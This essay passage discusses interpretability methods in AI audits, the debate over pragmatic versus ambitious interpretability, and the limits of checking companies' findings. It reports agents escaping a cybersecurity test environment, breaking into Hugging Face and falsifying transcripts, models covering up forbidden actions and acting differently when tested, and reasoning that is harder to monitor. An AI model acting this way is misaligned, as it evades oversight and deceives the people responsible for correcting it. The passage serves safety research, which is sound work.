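All of these checks test statements about the input, which can be compared with the text. Auditors mostly want to know about the model's internal computation, which can't be checked this way. Repetition across tokens is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the verbaliser may make the same plausible guess at each one. The descriptions are therefore best used as a source of hypotheses, as Anthropic did in the cases about foreign languages and the rigged tool.

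Describing each activation takes about 500 tokens, so describing the activation at every token becomes impractical for conversations longer than about 10,000 tokens, and auditors often examine longer ones.

### Practical results or understanding

The audit of Sonnet 4.5 became an example in a dispute about what interpretability research should aim for. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) announced that Google DeepMind's team had moved away from ambitious reverse engineering and towards directly solving problems that matter for safety. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk given the day after the post appeared, Nanda (2025) said that attempts at near-complete understanding had contributed nothing to the audit, and that the method that had worked was subtracting the activations on one prompt from those on another.

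Nanda's argument draws on his team's year of work with sparse autoencoders. The team spent the first half of 2024 trying to make the autoencoders reconstruct activations more accurately, and he thinks it learned little from this. It learned more by using them for tasks with a clear measure of success. The autoencoders were good at suggesting explanations that nobody had thought of, but simple probes and steering vectors were better at detecting or changing a concept that researchers could already name. He now recommends choosing a proxy task, which researchers can score today and which tracks a goal they can't yet measure. He still welcomes open-ended exploration, but his team aims to check after about two weeks whether it has led to anything they can confirm with such a task.

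Critics answer that this rewards results without understanding. They argue that studying a model's internals takes more effort than ignoring them, and that if both kinds of research are judged by the same score, only the work that raises the score will continue, whether or not it explains how the model works. Some add that nobody could have justified Newton's or Darwin's discoveries in advance by pointing to their uses. Defenders reply that most progress comes from partial steps, and that incomplete understanding of models has already proved useful.

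The Sonnet audit supports neither side fully. Simple subtraction worked, but so did a sparse autoencoder feature, one of the two vectors with the broadest effects in the longer scenarios. The audit also had no score that could show when the steering had succeeded. A vector that raised misaligned actions to 8% might have revealed the model's ordinary behaviour or damaged its judgement, and choosing the vector that raised the figure most would favour vectors that damage judgement. To tell which happened, someone has to know what the vector does inside the model. This is the kind of understanding the critics want to protect, though it need not be a complete account of the network.

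Anthropic's team has made a similar change. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* in December that the team had shifted from a long-term effort to explain models fully towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that auditors may soon learn less from what models write. Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve harder problems than earlier Claude models without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Another reason is that models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to know why they did so.

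Lindsey adds that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has been difficult, but translating activations into text is proving tractable. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, but its team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary defence. This fits the published evidence, in which nearly every useful description needed a second method to confirm it.

### Checking a company's findings

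The published cases are those in which reading a model's internals led to a finding. They show that these methods can uncover a real fault, as with the mistranslated training examples, but not how often the methods would miss one or raise a false alarm. To measure those error rates, a company would have to record what each description suggested before anyone investigated, and publish the failures along with the successes.

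Outsiders can rarely repeat the work, since they don't have the weights. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have released code and trained autoencoders for open models, so other researchers can test the method but not the findings about Claude. Even invited investigators may have little access. In July 2026, AI agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI escaped from their restricted environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) recounts how two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. They worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts, and METR found that the agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. METR could not run the main model involved, and OpenAI stated that its own researchers couldn't either. If so, nobody at the time could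 have used interventions to test why the agents acted as they did.

Even full access would not show what Sonnet 4.5 would have done if the same scenarios had been real, so researchers would have no right answer to compare their results with. They can get closer by building models whose behaviour in tests and in real use they already know. *Tim Hua's Shortform* mentions training several models to act differently when tested. Steering such a model so that it doesn't recognise tests should bring out the behaviour its makers trained into it, and an auditor can count how often it does. A method that failed this check would deserve little trust in a real audit, although one that passed might still miss a tendency that nobody had deliberately trained into a model.
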